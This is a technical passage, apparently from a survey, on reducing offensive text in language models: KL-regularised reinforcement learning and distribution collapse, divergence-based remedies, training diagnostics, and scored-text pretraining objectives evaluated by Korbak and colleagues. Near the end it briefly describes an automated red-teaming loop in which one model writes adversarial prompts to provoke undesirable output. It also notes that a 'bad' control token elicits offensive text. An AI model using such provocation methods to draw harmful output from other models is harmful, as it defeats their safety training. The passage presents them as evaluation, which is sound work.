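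Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising expected return, or average reward, itself pushes a model towards collapse. In their view, the KL term only opposes this pressure, so it needs careful tuning. They instead divide each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the group of rollouts. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, this reduced the distance from the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. But free text rarely repeats word for word. In a group of eight different rollouts, each has a frequency of one eighth, so the division would not change their relative rewards unless the developer first grouped similar texts together.

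The three accounts differ when applied to a network with no limits, trained perfectly with an accept-or-reject reward and a very small β. Dymetman expects it to approach the filtered model and keep the base model's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues expect the same distribution, but would call it collapsed if the base model strongly favoured one answer. Sinha and colleagues' theorem describes the path of training under reward alone, so it does not apply to this optimum. All three accounts imply that a weak KL penalty offers little protection against collapse, and none treats a lack of exploration as the root cause.

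Most of the experiments behind these accounts use toy problems, mathematics, code or proofs, not toxicity. The base model often fails at those tasks, and becoming more accurate requires a large change. A base model that is clean 95% of the time has a J of 0.95 and little to gain from collapse. A model that always gives one polite reply, to which the base model gave a probability of 1%, has a J of 1 − 4.6β. This is higher than 0.95 only if β is below about 0.011, and at β = 0.25 it is −0.15. The pressure to collapse should therefore be weak at the β calculated above, but could become serious at β = 0.001.

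### Remedies and their results

Many proposed remedies use a forward KL divergence, but the term covers two different methods. One replaces the whole objective with a measure of the model's distance from the filtered model. The other keeps the reward and only reverses the penalty, from KL(π ‖ π0) to KL(π0 ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the penalty changes the target to a different family of distributions, so it is not equivalent to fitting the old target with a forward KL divergence.

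Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the first method. They take the filtered model p as the target and fit it with α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. During training, a text x earns

[p(x)/π(x)]^(1 − α) − 1.

An unacceptable text always gets a reward of −1. If an acceptable text is four times as probable under the filtered model as under the current model, its reward is 3 at α = 0, 1 at α = 0.5 and about 0.001 at α = 0.999. A low α therefore gives a large bonus to acceptable texts that the current model produces too rarely, while an α near 1 comes close to an ordinary accept-or-reject reward. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the bonus at 10 because training at low α is otherwise unstable.

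They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. GRPO without a KL penalty made single attempts succeed much more often, but the original model solved more problems when each model had 16 attempts per problem. On one problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. With α = 0.25, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method, and its single attempts also succeeded considerably more often than the original model's. With α close to 1, it matched reinforcement learning on single attempts and usually kept more variety.

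Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of variety. Their evidence is incomplete, since most of their reinforcement-learning baselines had β = 0 and so lacked the filtered model as a target. GRPO with β = 0.1 did preserve variety. The researchers also warn that their method follows the checker less strictly, which could matter more when developers use the method to control a model's behaviour. A low α may not be strict enough for someone who needs 99.9% clean text.

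Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, instead reverse the direction of the KL penalty. They penalise the model for moving away from its original correct answers, but only on training questions that the original model nearly always answers correctly. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on database queries. The second column is the success rate of a single answer, and the third is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16. The last is an average over mathematics tests that allowed between 8 and 64 attempts.

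| Method | Queries, one answer | Queries, 16 attempts | Mathematics, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL performed almost equally on these queries, which resemble the training data, but differed on less familiar tasks. On a second set of database queries, the original model found a correct answer within 16 attempts for 93.2% of questions, the forward-KL model for 85.7% and the reverse-KL model for 80.6%. In mathematics, the reverse-KL model lost 12 points and the forward-KL model lost none. Part of forward KL's advantage may come from rehearsing correct answers rather than from the direction of the penalty.

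Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, compare texts only within each group of rollouts. They compute each rollout's ideal share of the group from its reward, and penalise the squared difference between that share and the share the model gives it. On a set of hard optimisation problems, their measure of solution quality was 43.9% with this method and 40.1% with GRPO. The method cannot bring back a kind of text that no longer appears among the rollouts.

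GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards. They pick the acceptable rollout in a batch that is most likely under the base model, then give the other acceptable rollouts a bonus that cancels the effect of their lower probability under that model. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs then printed both numbers about equally often. They also tested creative chat, which is closer to ordinary conversation than proofs are. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 for the original model, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 with the bonus, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.25, so GRPO caused no clear loss on this measure, and only the 4.62 suggests a real gain.

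A more targeted remedy constrains only the acceptable part of the distribution. Write π⁺ for a model's distribution over acceptable texts and π⁻ for its distribution over the rest. The divergence from the base model then splits into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π0) = minimum cost of μ + μ KL(π⁺ ‖ π0⁺) + (1 − μ) KL(π⁻ ‖ π0⁻).

The earlier formula gives the first part, which is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues penalise only the change among acceptable texts, KL(π⁺ ‖ π0⁺). For each acceptable rollout, they take the log ratio of its probabilities under the trained model and the base model, then subtract the average log ratio of the acceptable rollouts in the group. The penalty is zero if all acceptable texts have become 5% more likely, but if one has gained much more than the others, only that one gets a positive penalty.

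Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. Their penalty with a weight of 1 preserved variety among correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.3, and it gave consistently higher accuracy. The benefit should be smaller for toxicity, because the unavoidable part of the KL penalty is tiny there. At β = 0.25, the ordinary penalty on the ideal model for becoming non-toxic is only 0.25 × 0.046, or about 0.012.

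*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one when training the same small Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. This does not necessarily contradict the results on proofs and queries, since variety is more valuable when a model gets many attempts.

The problem that Shah and colleagues found with KL gradient estimators makes such comparisons harder to interpret, because a result labelled "reverse KL" is informative only if the code computes the reverse gradient. The choice of estimator also matters in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, which uses the KL values of later tokens to decide how much credit an earlier token deserves. The estimator ρ − 1 − log ρ is never negative, so it can only lower that credit. The plain log ratio can raise or lower it, and gave better results.

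### Signs to watch during training

Average reward is the easiest quantity to track but the least useful for detecting collapse. If 95% of a base model's outputs are clean, its average accept-or-reject reward starts at 0.95, and that average can end near 1 whether the model's outputs stay varied or collapse. If the reward levels off while KL or repetition keeps rising, the model is still changing but not getting cleaner.

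KL divergence is more informative when compared with the minimum divergence needed to reach the current share of acceptable texts. Suppose a run started from the model whose output was 95% acceptable, has reached 99.9%, and shows a KL of 5 nats. That increase in the acceptable share requires only 0.046 nats. Nearly all the rest must come from changes in the relative probabilities of acceptable texts, because unacceptable texts now make up only 0.1% of the output. The model may be collapsing, or a graded score may be favouring some acceptable texts over others. In either case, a larger β or a coarser score is worth trying. KL estimates from small batches need some care because the average log ratio can be negative, even though the true divergence cannot.

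A fall in entropy can be harmless. Huang and colleagues point out that total entropy drops if a model merely shifts from a more varied group of texts to a less varied one. In their mathematics experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so better accuracy alone reduced the total considerably. The effect is small when offensive text is rare. If clean texts had an entropy of 150 nats and offensive ones 200, going from 95% to 99.9% clean would lower the total by less than 2%. A much larger fall suggests that the clean texts have become less varied. Measuring entropy among the acceptable rollouts alone tests this directly.

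Repetition can appear within a text, as recurring phrases, or between texts, as near-identical rollouts for the same prompt. Counting duplicates in each group of rollouts takes little compute and would have revealed the 16 identical proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues found that the base model also gave those proofs a high probability, so measuring perplexity under the base model would not have flagged them.

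These checks should include some prompts from outside the training set. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, reverse KL looked as good as forward KL on queries like those in training, but did worse on the second set of queries and in mathematics. If the signs of collapse worsen as β is lowered, Dymetman's result with the fully flexible model suggests going back to a checkpoint trained with a larger β and lowering β in smaller steps.

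## Learning from scored text: weighting, filtering and control tokens

Reinforcement learning needs new rollouts at every step, because it scores what the current model writes. A developer can instead score text that already exists and let the scores change how the model learns from it. The model then never has to write anything during training. Korbak and colleagues tried five objectives of this kind in their work on pretraining. They split each document x into sentences s₁, s₂, … and give each sentence a reward R(sᵢ), which for offensiveness is minus its toxicity probability. Write hᵢ for everything in the document before sentence i. Ordinary pretraining then maximises

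log π(x) = Σ log π(sᵢ | hᵢ),

and each of the five objectives changes this sum in some way.

### Filtering

Filtering keeps the formula but drops some documents:

log π(x) if the average of R(sᵢ) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

Korbak and colleagues set the threshold t at a percentile of the documents' average scores. They also kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so if the filter removes half of the corpus, the model trains on the other half twice.

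The main weakness of filtering is that it keeps or removes whole documents. It will probably keep the earlier example of a 40-sentence document with one insult, and the model will then train on the insult with the same weight as the other sentences. A stricter threshold would remove the insult along with 39 harmless sentences.

### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression keeps every sentence but gives some of them less weight:

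Σ exp(R(sᵢ)/β) log π(sᵢ | hᵢ).

The coefficient β has the same role as in KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The table shows the weights for three kinds of sentence.

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless sentence | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Harmless sentence that names a minority, overrated by the classifier | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
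| Insult | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.00007 |

At β = 1 the method has very little effect. Toxicity cannot exceed 1, so no sentence's weight falls below 0.37. If 5% of sentences are insults like the one in the table and the rest are harmless, the insults' share of the total weight falls only to 2%. At β = 0.1 their share falls to about four in a million, but harmless sentences about the minority lose 95% of their weight, so a small β makes the classifier's bias a serious problem.

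All the weights are positive, so the method never directly lowers the probability of an insult. The insult becomes less likely only because other sentences get more weight. Using only positive weights keeps training stable. If a developer instead subtracted log π(insult) from the objective, that term would add 4.6 when the insult's probability is 0.01 and 13.8 when it is one in a million, and it would grow without limit as the probability approached zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how negative examples can wreck a model in this way, and notes that dropping them gives the objective an upper limit.

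### The link to reinforcement learning

Weighting text by exp(r/β) leads to the same form of target distribution as KL-regularised reinforcement learning. To see this, give each whole text x a single reward r(x), and let p(x) be its share of the corpus. The weighted objective is

Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/β) log π(x).

Dividing the weighted shares by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution:

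Z = Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/β),  p\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The objective is therefore Z Σ p\*(x) log π(x), which the definitions of entropy and KL divergence turn into

−Z [KL(p\* ‖ π) + H(p\*)].

Neither Z nor H(p\*) depends on the model, so maximising the weighted likelihood minimises KL(p\* ‖ π). The target p\* has the same form as π\*, with the corpus in place of the base model. But KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), with the model first.

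Filtering is the limit of weighting as β approaches 0, if acceptable texts have a reward of 0 and all others −1. A bad text then has a weight of exp(−1/β), which is 0.37 at β = 1, 0.00005 at β = 0.1, and zero in the limit. Only the acceptable texts remain, in their original proportions. With a graded score and no threshold, only the single best text would remain in the limit, as it did for π\*.

The direction of the KL divergence affects how noisy training is. Huang and colleagues compare the two directions for distillation, in which one model learns to match another. When the model already matches its target, reverse-KL updates are exactly zero for every sample, while forward-KL updates still fluctuate. But when the model is far from its target, reverse-KL updates can be much noisier than forward-KL updates. The forward direction therefore suits a network at the start of pretraining, which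 writes only gibberish and is very far from its target.

### Whole texts and single sentences

The derivation is exact if each text has one weight. With a weight for each sentence, as Korbak and colleagues use, it holds only for the next sentence given what came before. A model of unlimited capacity would learn

π(s | h) = p(s | h) exp(R(s)/β) / Z(h),

where Z(h) differs from one context to another. Multiplying these probabilities over a document does not give p\*(x), because no sentence's weight takes into account what that sentence tends to lead to.

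Suppose half of the documents in a corpus open with a complaint about a neighbour and half with a remark about the weather. All the openings are civil, but an insult follows half of the complaints and none of the weather remarks. With β = 0.1, weighting whole documents removes practically all those with insults, and complaints then open a third of the remaining documents. If single sentences are weighted instead, complaints still open half of the model's documents, and only the second sentence changes. Weighting sentences preserves more of the corpus, but the model will more often write text that an insult is likely to follow.

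### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression compares each reward with what one would expect at that point in the text. A small extra layer on top of the network produces an estimate V, at every token, of the reward of the current sentence. The difference R − V is called the advantage, and the objective is

α Σ exp[(R − V)/β] log π(token | earlier text) − (1 − α) Σ (V − R)²,

where both sums run over all tokens. The second sum trains V, and α sets the balance between the two tasks.

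In an encyclopedia article, V is close to zero, so the weights are about the same as without it. In a forum quarrel, V might be −0.6. With β = 0.1, a civil reply with a reward near zero then has a weight of exp(6), or about 400. An insult with a reward of −0.95 has a weight of 0.03, which is small but about 400 times its weight without V.

In principle, subtracting the estimate V doesn't change the distribution the model learns. If V depends only on the text before a token, subtracting it multiplies the weights of all possible next tokens by the same factor, which cancels when their probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. V changes only how much each context counts in training. This matters because a real network has limited capacity, but the change doesn't always help. Once an offensive word has appeared, a good estimate of the sentence's reward is already about −0.95, so the advantage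 is near zero and the model learns the rest of the insult at nearly full weight. The estimate is also unreliable early in training, and it shares the network's parameters with the language model.

The method comes from reinforcement learning, where it weights text generated by earlier versions of the model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues point out that the target in that setting changes at each iteration. A pretraining corpus, by contrast, stays the same throughout training.

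### Unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training is the only one of the five objectives that pushes down the probability of bad text directly. Sentences with rewards above a threshold t contribute their ordinary log likelihood. Each token w in the other sentences contributes

α log[1 − π(w | earlier text)],

which is the log probability of all the *other* tokens at that position, times a coefficient α. The expression is never greater than zero, so it avoids the unlimited gain described above.

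But the formula penalizes every word of a bad sentence, including the harmless ones. It pushes down each word's logit, the number behind its probability, in proportion to that probability. In "Get out of my way, you idiot", if the model gives "of" a probability of 0.7 and "idiot" 0.02, the push on "of" is 35 times as strong. The strongest pushes therefore fall on the most predictable words, which are mostly grammatical words and parts of set phrases.

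Good sentences that contain the same words push the other way, but they cannot fully make up for it. Suppose that "as a matter" is always followed by "of", and that 20% of the sentences with this phrase are bad. With α = 1, the model maximises

0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q),

where q is the probability it gives to "of". The best value is q = 0.8. The other 0.2 has to go to words that never follow the phrase in the corpus, so the model has learned to write bad English. Reward-weighted regression would leave q at 1, because good and bad sentences agree on the next word and all the weights are positive.

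### Conditional training

Conditional training puts a control token in front of each sentence, "good" if its reward is at least t and "bad" if not. The model then learns the labelled document by ordinary maximum likelihood:

log π(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …),

where cᵢ is the control token for sentence i. To generate text, the developer starts with "good". Earlier work had used control tokens for whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better.

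Bayes' rule shows what the model learns. If the labels apply to whole texts, a model that imitates the labelled corpus perfectly will, after the token "good", write text with the probabilities

p(x | good) = p(x) p(good | x) / p(good).

With a fixed threshold, p(good | x) is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest, so p(x | good) is the distribution that filtering aims at. If rewards are zero or negative, a developer could also reach the softer targets by labeling each text "good" at random with probability exp(r(x)/β), and p(x | good) would then equal p\*(x).

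Conditional training and filtering can have the same target, but filtering discards the bad documents, while conditional training keeps them. The model can then learn facts, vocabulary and grammar from them while associating their tone with the control token for bad text. Conditional training can also use a strict threshold without losing any training text, whereas the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried left only 22% of the corpus.

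In his thesis, Korbak describes both this method and fine-tuning as ways to condition a language model on human preferences, and he presents this method as the most direct. The decision transformer, a similar method for robots, learns from recorded behaviour to predict actions given the reward that followed. A user then asks it for actions that go with a high reward.

With labels for single sentences, Bayes' rule applies only approximately, for the same reason as before. A "good" token at the start applies only to the first sentence. Repeating it before every sentence steers each continuation towards good text, but does not make the text any less likely to open with a complaint about neighbours. The model also learns to predict the control tokens as part of the text, so it may write "bad" before a later sentence unless the generating program blocks that token.

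A more basic weakness of control tokens is that the model can still write offensive text, and anyone who can insert the token "bad" can make it do so. Filtering adds no such token, though a filtered model may still learn offensive language from text the filter missed.

### The corpus as anchor

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning keeps the trained model close to the base model, whereas the methods above keep it close to the text in the corpus. At the beginning of pretraining, only the corpus can serve this purpose, because no base model exists yet.

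If the base model were a perfect imitation of the corpus, p\* and π\* would be identical for the same rewards and the same β. Real base models differ from their corpora, for example by repeating themselves more and inventing citations. Reinforcement learning starts from a model with these faults, but it can penalise them because they appear in the rollouts. Scores on existing text apply only to what people wrote, so no weight or label can teach the model to avoid a particular made-up citation that appears nowhere in the corpus.

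The corpus protects well against distribution collapse, because the target includes every acceptable text in it and the forward divergence heavily penalises a model for leaving any of them out. Making offensive text very rare is harder. A model that gives 1% of its probability to offensive text and otherwise matches the filtered corpus has a divergence of −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, from its target. The other errors of a limited network can easily mask a loss this small. A developer who needs at most one offensive text in 100,000 should therefore not expect weighting alone to achieve it.

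### Generation with distributional control

None of the five objectives can balance a feature across many texts, such as the share of biographies that are about women. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, handle such requirements with a method that also uses weighted likelihood, but with the base model as its anchor. The target for texts about science and women, mentioned earlier, is of this kind. Many distributions will meet a developer's requirements, and the method picks the one with the lowest KL divergence from the base model. With φᵢ(x) equal to 1 if a text has feature i and 0 otherwise, it has the form

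P(x) = π0(x) exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)),

divided by its sum. This is the exponential form again, with the λs in place of r/β.

With one feature, λ is the log of the factor by which the odds must change. The base model in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were of women. Raising that share to 50% multiplies the odds by 12.5, so λ is log 12.5, or 2.53. With several features that may overlap, they draw a large sample of texts from the base model, weight each text by exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)), compute the weighted frequency of each feature, and adjust the λs until the frequencies are close to the required ones.

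The second stage trains a network to write texts with these probabilities. The program draws a text x from a proposal distribution q, which is at first the base model, and changes the parameters in the direction

[P(x)/q(x)] ∇log π(x).

The ratio is an importance weight, which corrects for drawing texts from q instead of the target. At the start it is 12.5 for a biography of a woman and 1 for any other, so the first round is reward-weighted regression on text sampled from the base model. The trained model replaces q whenever it is closer to the target than q is. If 40% of its biographies are about women by then, the two weights differ only by a factor of 1.5. Replacing q is most useful for rare features. If one text in 10,000 contains the required word, nearly all samples from the base model have a weight of zero.

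The table gives some of Khalifa and colleagues' results.

| Requirements | Feature | Before | After | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women | Women | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Four fields at once | Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |
| Only scientists, half women | Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 100% |
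| | Women | 7.4% | 28.8% | 50% |

Every figure moved toward its target, but several remained far from it. One reason may be that further progress would barely improve the objective. Judging by the share of women alone, the divergence from the target is 0.65 nats when the share is 7.4% and 0.04 when it is 36.7%. The table has no reinforcement-learning results for comparison because a fixed reward for each text could not express these goals.

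The comparison is possible when every text must have the feature, as in the six GPT-2 tasks described earlier. The third method in those tasks was an improved version of distributional control. The table shows Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues' measurements for one of the tasks, producing text that a classifier judges to be positive in tone. Self-BLEU-5 measures similarity between texts by how many short phrases the samples share.

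| Method | Positive texts | KL from original model | Distinct words within a text | Similarity between texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 17% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Reward only | 100% | 80.1 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 98% | 6.0 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Distributional control | 60% | 1.9 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training on reward alone produced texts that repeated themselves. Adding a KL penalty removed this repetition, but the texts were still more similar to each other than those from distributional control. However, 40% of the texts from distributional control lacked the required tone.

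The model in the last row has a low divergence, but it also produced a smaller share of positive texts. By the formula from the previous section, a shift from 17% to 98% positive texts requires a divergence of at least 1.6 nats, and a shift to 60% requires at least 0.46. Both methods diverged by about four times the minimum for their shift. A fairer test would compare them at the same share of positive texts.

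The samples are better evidence for distributional control. Khalifa and colleagues drew 10,000 texts from each of their models after training for a "very positive" tone. The model trained with a KL-penalised reward produced "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times and a second piece of newspaper boilerplate 3,560 times. The model trained to maximise P(x) itself produced the journalism sentence all 10,000 times. The examples they print from distributional control each appeared once. Distributional control used the same P(x), but its model learned to sample in proportion to P(x) rather than find its maximum.

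### Filtered training as a bound on reward

A more recent line of work connects filtering to plain reinforcement learning, without a KL term. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that training on filtered text maximises a lower bound on the average reward, if the reward is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the same argument. It starts from the fact that u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive number u. Let c be the acceptable share of the original texts, and take u = π(x)/p(x). Then

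J(π) = Σ p(x) r(x) [π(x)/p(x)] ≥ c + c × average of log[π(x)/p(x)] over the acceptable texts.

Only log π(x) depends on the model, so raising the right-hand side means maximising the likelihood of the acceptable texts. (Zhu and colleagues print the bound without the terms that don't depend on the model. In that form it is true of any model, because the right-hand side is never positive.)

The two sides are equal when the model matches the original texts, and the gap between them grows as the model changes. The bound is highest for the filtered distribution, where it equals c(1 − log c), while the true average reward there is 1. If 95% of the texts are acceptable, the bound is 0.999, which is almost exact. If half are acceptable it is 0.85, and if 1% are it is 0.06. Filtered training therefore comes very close to maximising the reward when the aim is to remove rare offensive text. The bound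 is much less informative when the aim is to teach a model to solve problems it usually fails.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving each accepted text an extra weight, π(x)/p(x), which grows as the model assigns that text a higher probability. They report that this can improve on ordinary training with curated data, and that a model trained this way scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the method keeps the weights between 0.2 and 1.8. Without these limits, the average update would equal the gradient of J.

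For detoxification, a tighter bound on the average reward J is not clearly better. J does not measure variety, whereas the looser bound has a single optimum, which preserves the variety of the corpus. Tightening the bound brings it closer to J and so restores some of the pressure to collapse onto a narrow range of text.

Zhu and colleagues found a problem of this kind in dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each example by π(x), its current probability under the model. As training goes on, the model concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and drifts away from the base model. This happens because π(x) ∇log π(x) equals ∇π(x), so the method in effect maximises the average of p(x), a text's probability in the data, over the model's own texts. A model does best on this objective by writing only the most common text. If a phrase in the data continues one way 60% of the time and another way 40%,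 ordinary likelihood training learns those proportions, but the optimum under dynamic fine-tuning is to choose the first every time.

To address this, they add a small penalty on KL(π0 ‖ π), the forward divergence from the base model. The table shows average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples, with Llama 2 7B for the medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics.

| Method | Medical questions | Mathematics |
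|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with KL penalty | 31.0% | 16.8% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning with KL penalty | 42.0% | 28.8% |

Without the penalty, dynamic fine-tuning did well in mathematics but left the medical model worse than before training. The penalty helped little or not at all with ordinary fine-tuning, where the variety of the data already keeps the model from drifting. The test questions each have one right answer, so a model can score well after losing most of the variety in its output, but a model trained on a corpus of civil text needs to keep that variety.

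## Pretraining with human preferences: the 2023 comparison of objectives

Korbak and colleagues (2023) compared five objectives that researchers already knew from fine-tuning, controlled generation and robotics. The new step was to apply them from the first token of pretraining and measure them side by side. Later work on pretraining still builds on this experiment, but its scale is now outdated. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) put quality labels on training text for a 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens.

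### Three tasks and two measures

Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and started from random parameters. Two of the tasks used text from the Pile, a large public collection, and the third used Python files from GitHub.

| Task | Unit scored | Scorer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding offensive text | Sentence | Detoxify | Probability of being toxic |
| Avoiding personal information | Sentence | Scrubadub, which combines search patterns with a program that recognises names | Items found per character |
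| Following Python's official style guide, PEP 8 | Line | pycodestyle, a rule checker | Violations per character |

For the personal-information task, Scrubadub searches text for the names of people, places and organisations, as well as e-mail addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers. By this measure, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" contains two pieces of personal information, and a model with a perfect score would never name anyone.

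After training, each model wrote 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt. The scorer that had supplied the training rewards graded these texts, and the model's misalignment score is their average penalty.

The measure of general ability was closeness to GPT-3. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 texts of up to 64 tokens from GPT-3 (or, for Python, from OpenAI's code model Codex) and estimated

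KL(GPT-3 ‖ π) ≈ average of [log p(x) − log π(x)],

where p(x) is GPT-3's own probability for the text. They used the same texts for every model, so the first term is constant. A lower KL simply means that a model gives GPT-3's writing a higher probability.

As they acknowledge, this measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. The distortion should be small for offensive text. If 1% of GPT-3's texts are offensive and a model makes each of them 100 times less likely, its KL rises by only 0.01 × log 100, or about 0.05 nats. But ordinary text often names a person or a place, so a model that has learned to avoid names will give much of GPT-3's writing a low probability. Its KL will then rise even if it has lost no other ability.

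### Results by objective

On offensive text, ordinary pretraining ended with a misalignment score of 0.0141 and conditional training with 0.0011, about 13 times lower. These scores are averages over 4,096 texts, so at most 115 of the ordinary model's texts and 9 of the conditional model's could have had a toxicity of 0.5 or more. With so few toxic texts, chance could easily shift the lower score by a third, but it could not explain a thirteenfold difference. The improvement also held for the worst texts, as the expected highest score among 25 samples fell by a similar factor.

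Conditional training also had the lowest KL from GPT-3 of the five objectives on this task, so it beat the other four on both measures. On the other two tasks it offered one of the best available compromises, meaning that no other objective did better on both measures at once. (One caption in the paper calls it the outright winner on Python style too, but the text says that filtering had a better misalignment score there.)

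Filtering achieved the lowest or second-lowest misalignment in every task, but on personal information and Python style, its models diverged further from GPT-3 than those trained with any other objective. The filtering thresholds help explain this divergence. For personal information, a document stayed in the corpus only if it had fewer than about one detected item per 3,500 characters, so names were rare in the remaining text.

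Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on the other two tasks. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression improved only slightly on ordinary pretraining in any task, and their models diverged considerably more from GPT-3.

With conditional training and filtering, the misalignment score kept falling until the end of training and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Korbak and colleagues infer that more data would have lowered it further.

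### Why weighting did poorly

The settings in the paper's appendix suggest that the experiment was not a fair test of weighting. For offensive text, both weighting methods used β = 1. At that value, as calculated in the previous section, no sentence's weight in reward-weighted regression can fall below 0.37, so even a perfectly trained model could reduce the frequency of toxic sentences by at most a factor of 2.7. That would lower the misalignment score from 0.0141 to about 0.005, still nearly five times the score of conditional training.

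For the other two tasks, reward-weighted regression used β = 10, and the weighting has even less effect because the rewards are tiny. A sentence of 100 characters with two names has a reward of −0.02, and exp(−0.02/10) is 0.998. The sentence loses 0.2% of its weight, so the method is almost the same as ordinary pretraining. Advantage-weighted regression used β = 0.1 for personal information. If we ignore its estimate of the expected reward, the same sentence would keep about 82% of its weight.

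Conditional training and filtering were far stricter than weighting. Their toxicity thresholds were 0.00056 and 0.00078, so they treat a sentence scoring 0.0005 differently from one scoring 0.01. Weighting with β = 1 gives the two sentences nearly equal weights, 0.9995 and 0.99.

Korbak and colleagues chose each β as the best of those they tried, judging by misalignment and KL together. Smaller values may have done worse, for instance because they discard too much harmless text. The appendix doesn't show whether they did, because it compares several thresholds but not several values of β.

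The loss of ability in the weighted models probably has a different cause. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test. The batch size is the number of training examples used in each parameter update.

| Objective | Batch size, offensive text | GLUE | Batch size, personal information | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64 | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 |
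| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 64 | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 1,024 | 66.0 | 64 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 1,024 | 58.2 | 64 | 70.1 |

A network with random parameters, trained only on the GLUE tasks, scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression on the toxicity task scored not far above a model with no pretraining. The weights can't easily explain this, since nearly every sentence had a weight close to 1. The larger batch size may explain it, because with a fixed token budget, a batch 16 times as large means a sixteenth as many updates. In the personal-information task, where the weighting methods used the same batch size as the others, they scored about as well as ordinary pretraining. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that weak weighting does little, but we can't infer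 much from them about strong weighting.

### Benchmarks and the exception for code

Conditional training came close to ordinary pretraining on GLUE in both text tasks, with differences no larger than the variation between repeated runs. It was also slightly more accurate on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

Unlikelihood training had very low accuracy on LAMBADA after the toxicity task, though not after the personal-information task. Its toxicity threshold of 0.00078 may explain this. Many harmless sentences score above the threshold, so the objective lowered the model's confidence even in predictable words, and LAMBADA measures that confidence. The same damage may account for some of the model's low toxicity, because a classifier is unlikely to flag garbled text.

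Conditional training, which had otherwise done well, did less well on code. Korbak and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and allowed up to 100 attempts per problem. Ordinary pretraining did better than most of the alternatives, by a wider margin than on the language tests. Only filtering caught up with it, when the models had all 100 attempts. Conditional training did no better than either weighting method, and unlikelihood did worst. Marking lines for their style therefore seems to have made the models somewhat worse at writing programs that work, which matters much more than correct spacing.

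### Adversarial prompts

A model that avoids undesirable text when it writes unprompted may still produce it when provoked. To test this, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, write prompts meant to elicit such text. Each round produced 20 new prompts. The model under test answered each one 512 times, and the prompts that worked best were the most likely to be used as examples in the next round. They ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times for each model.

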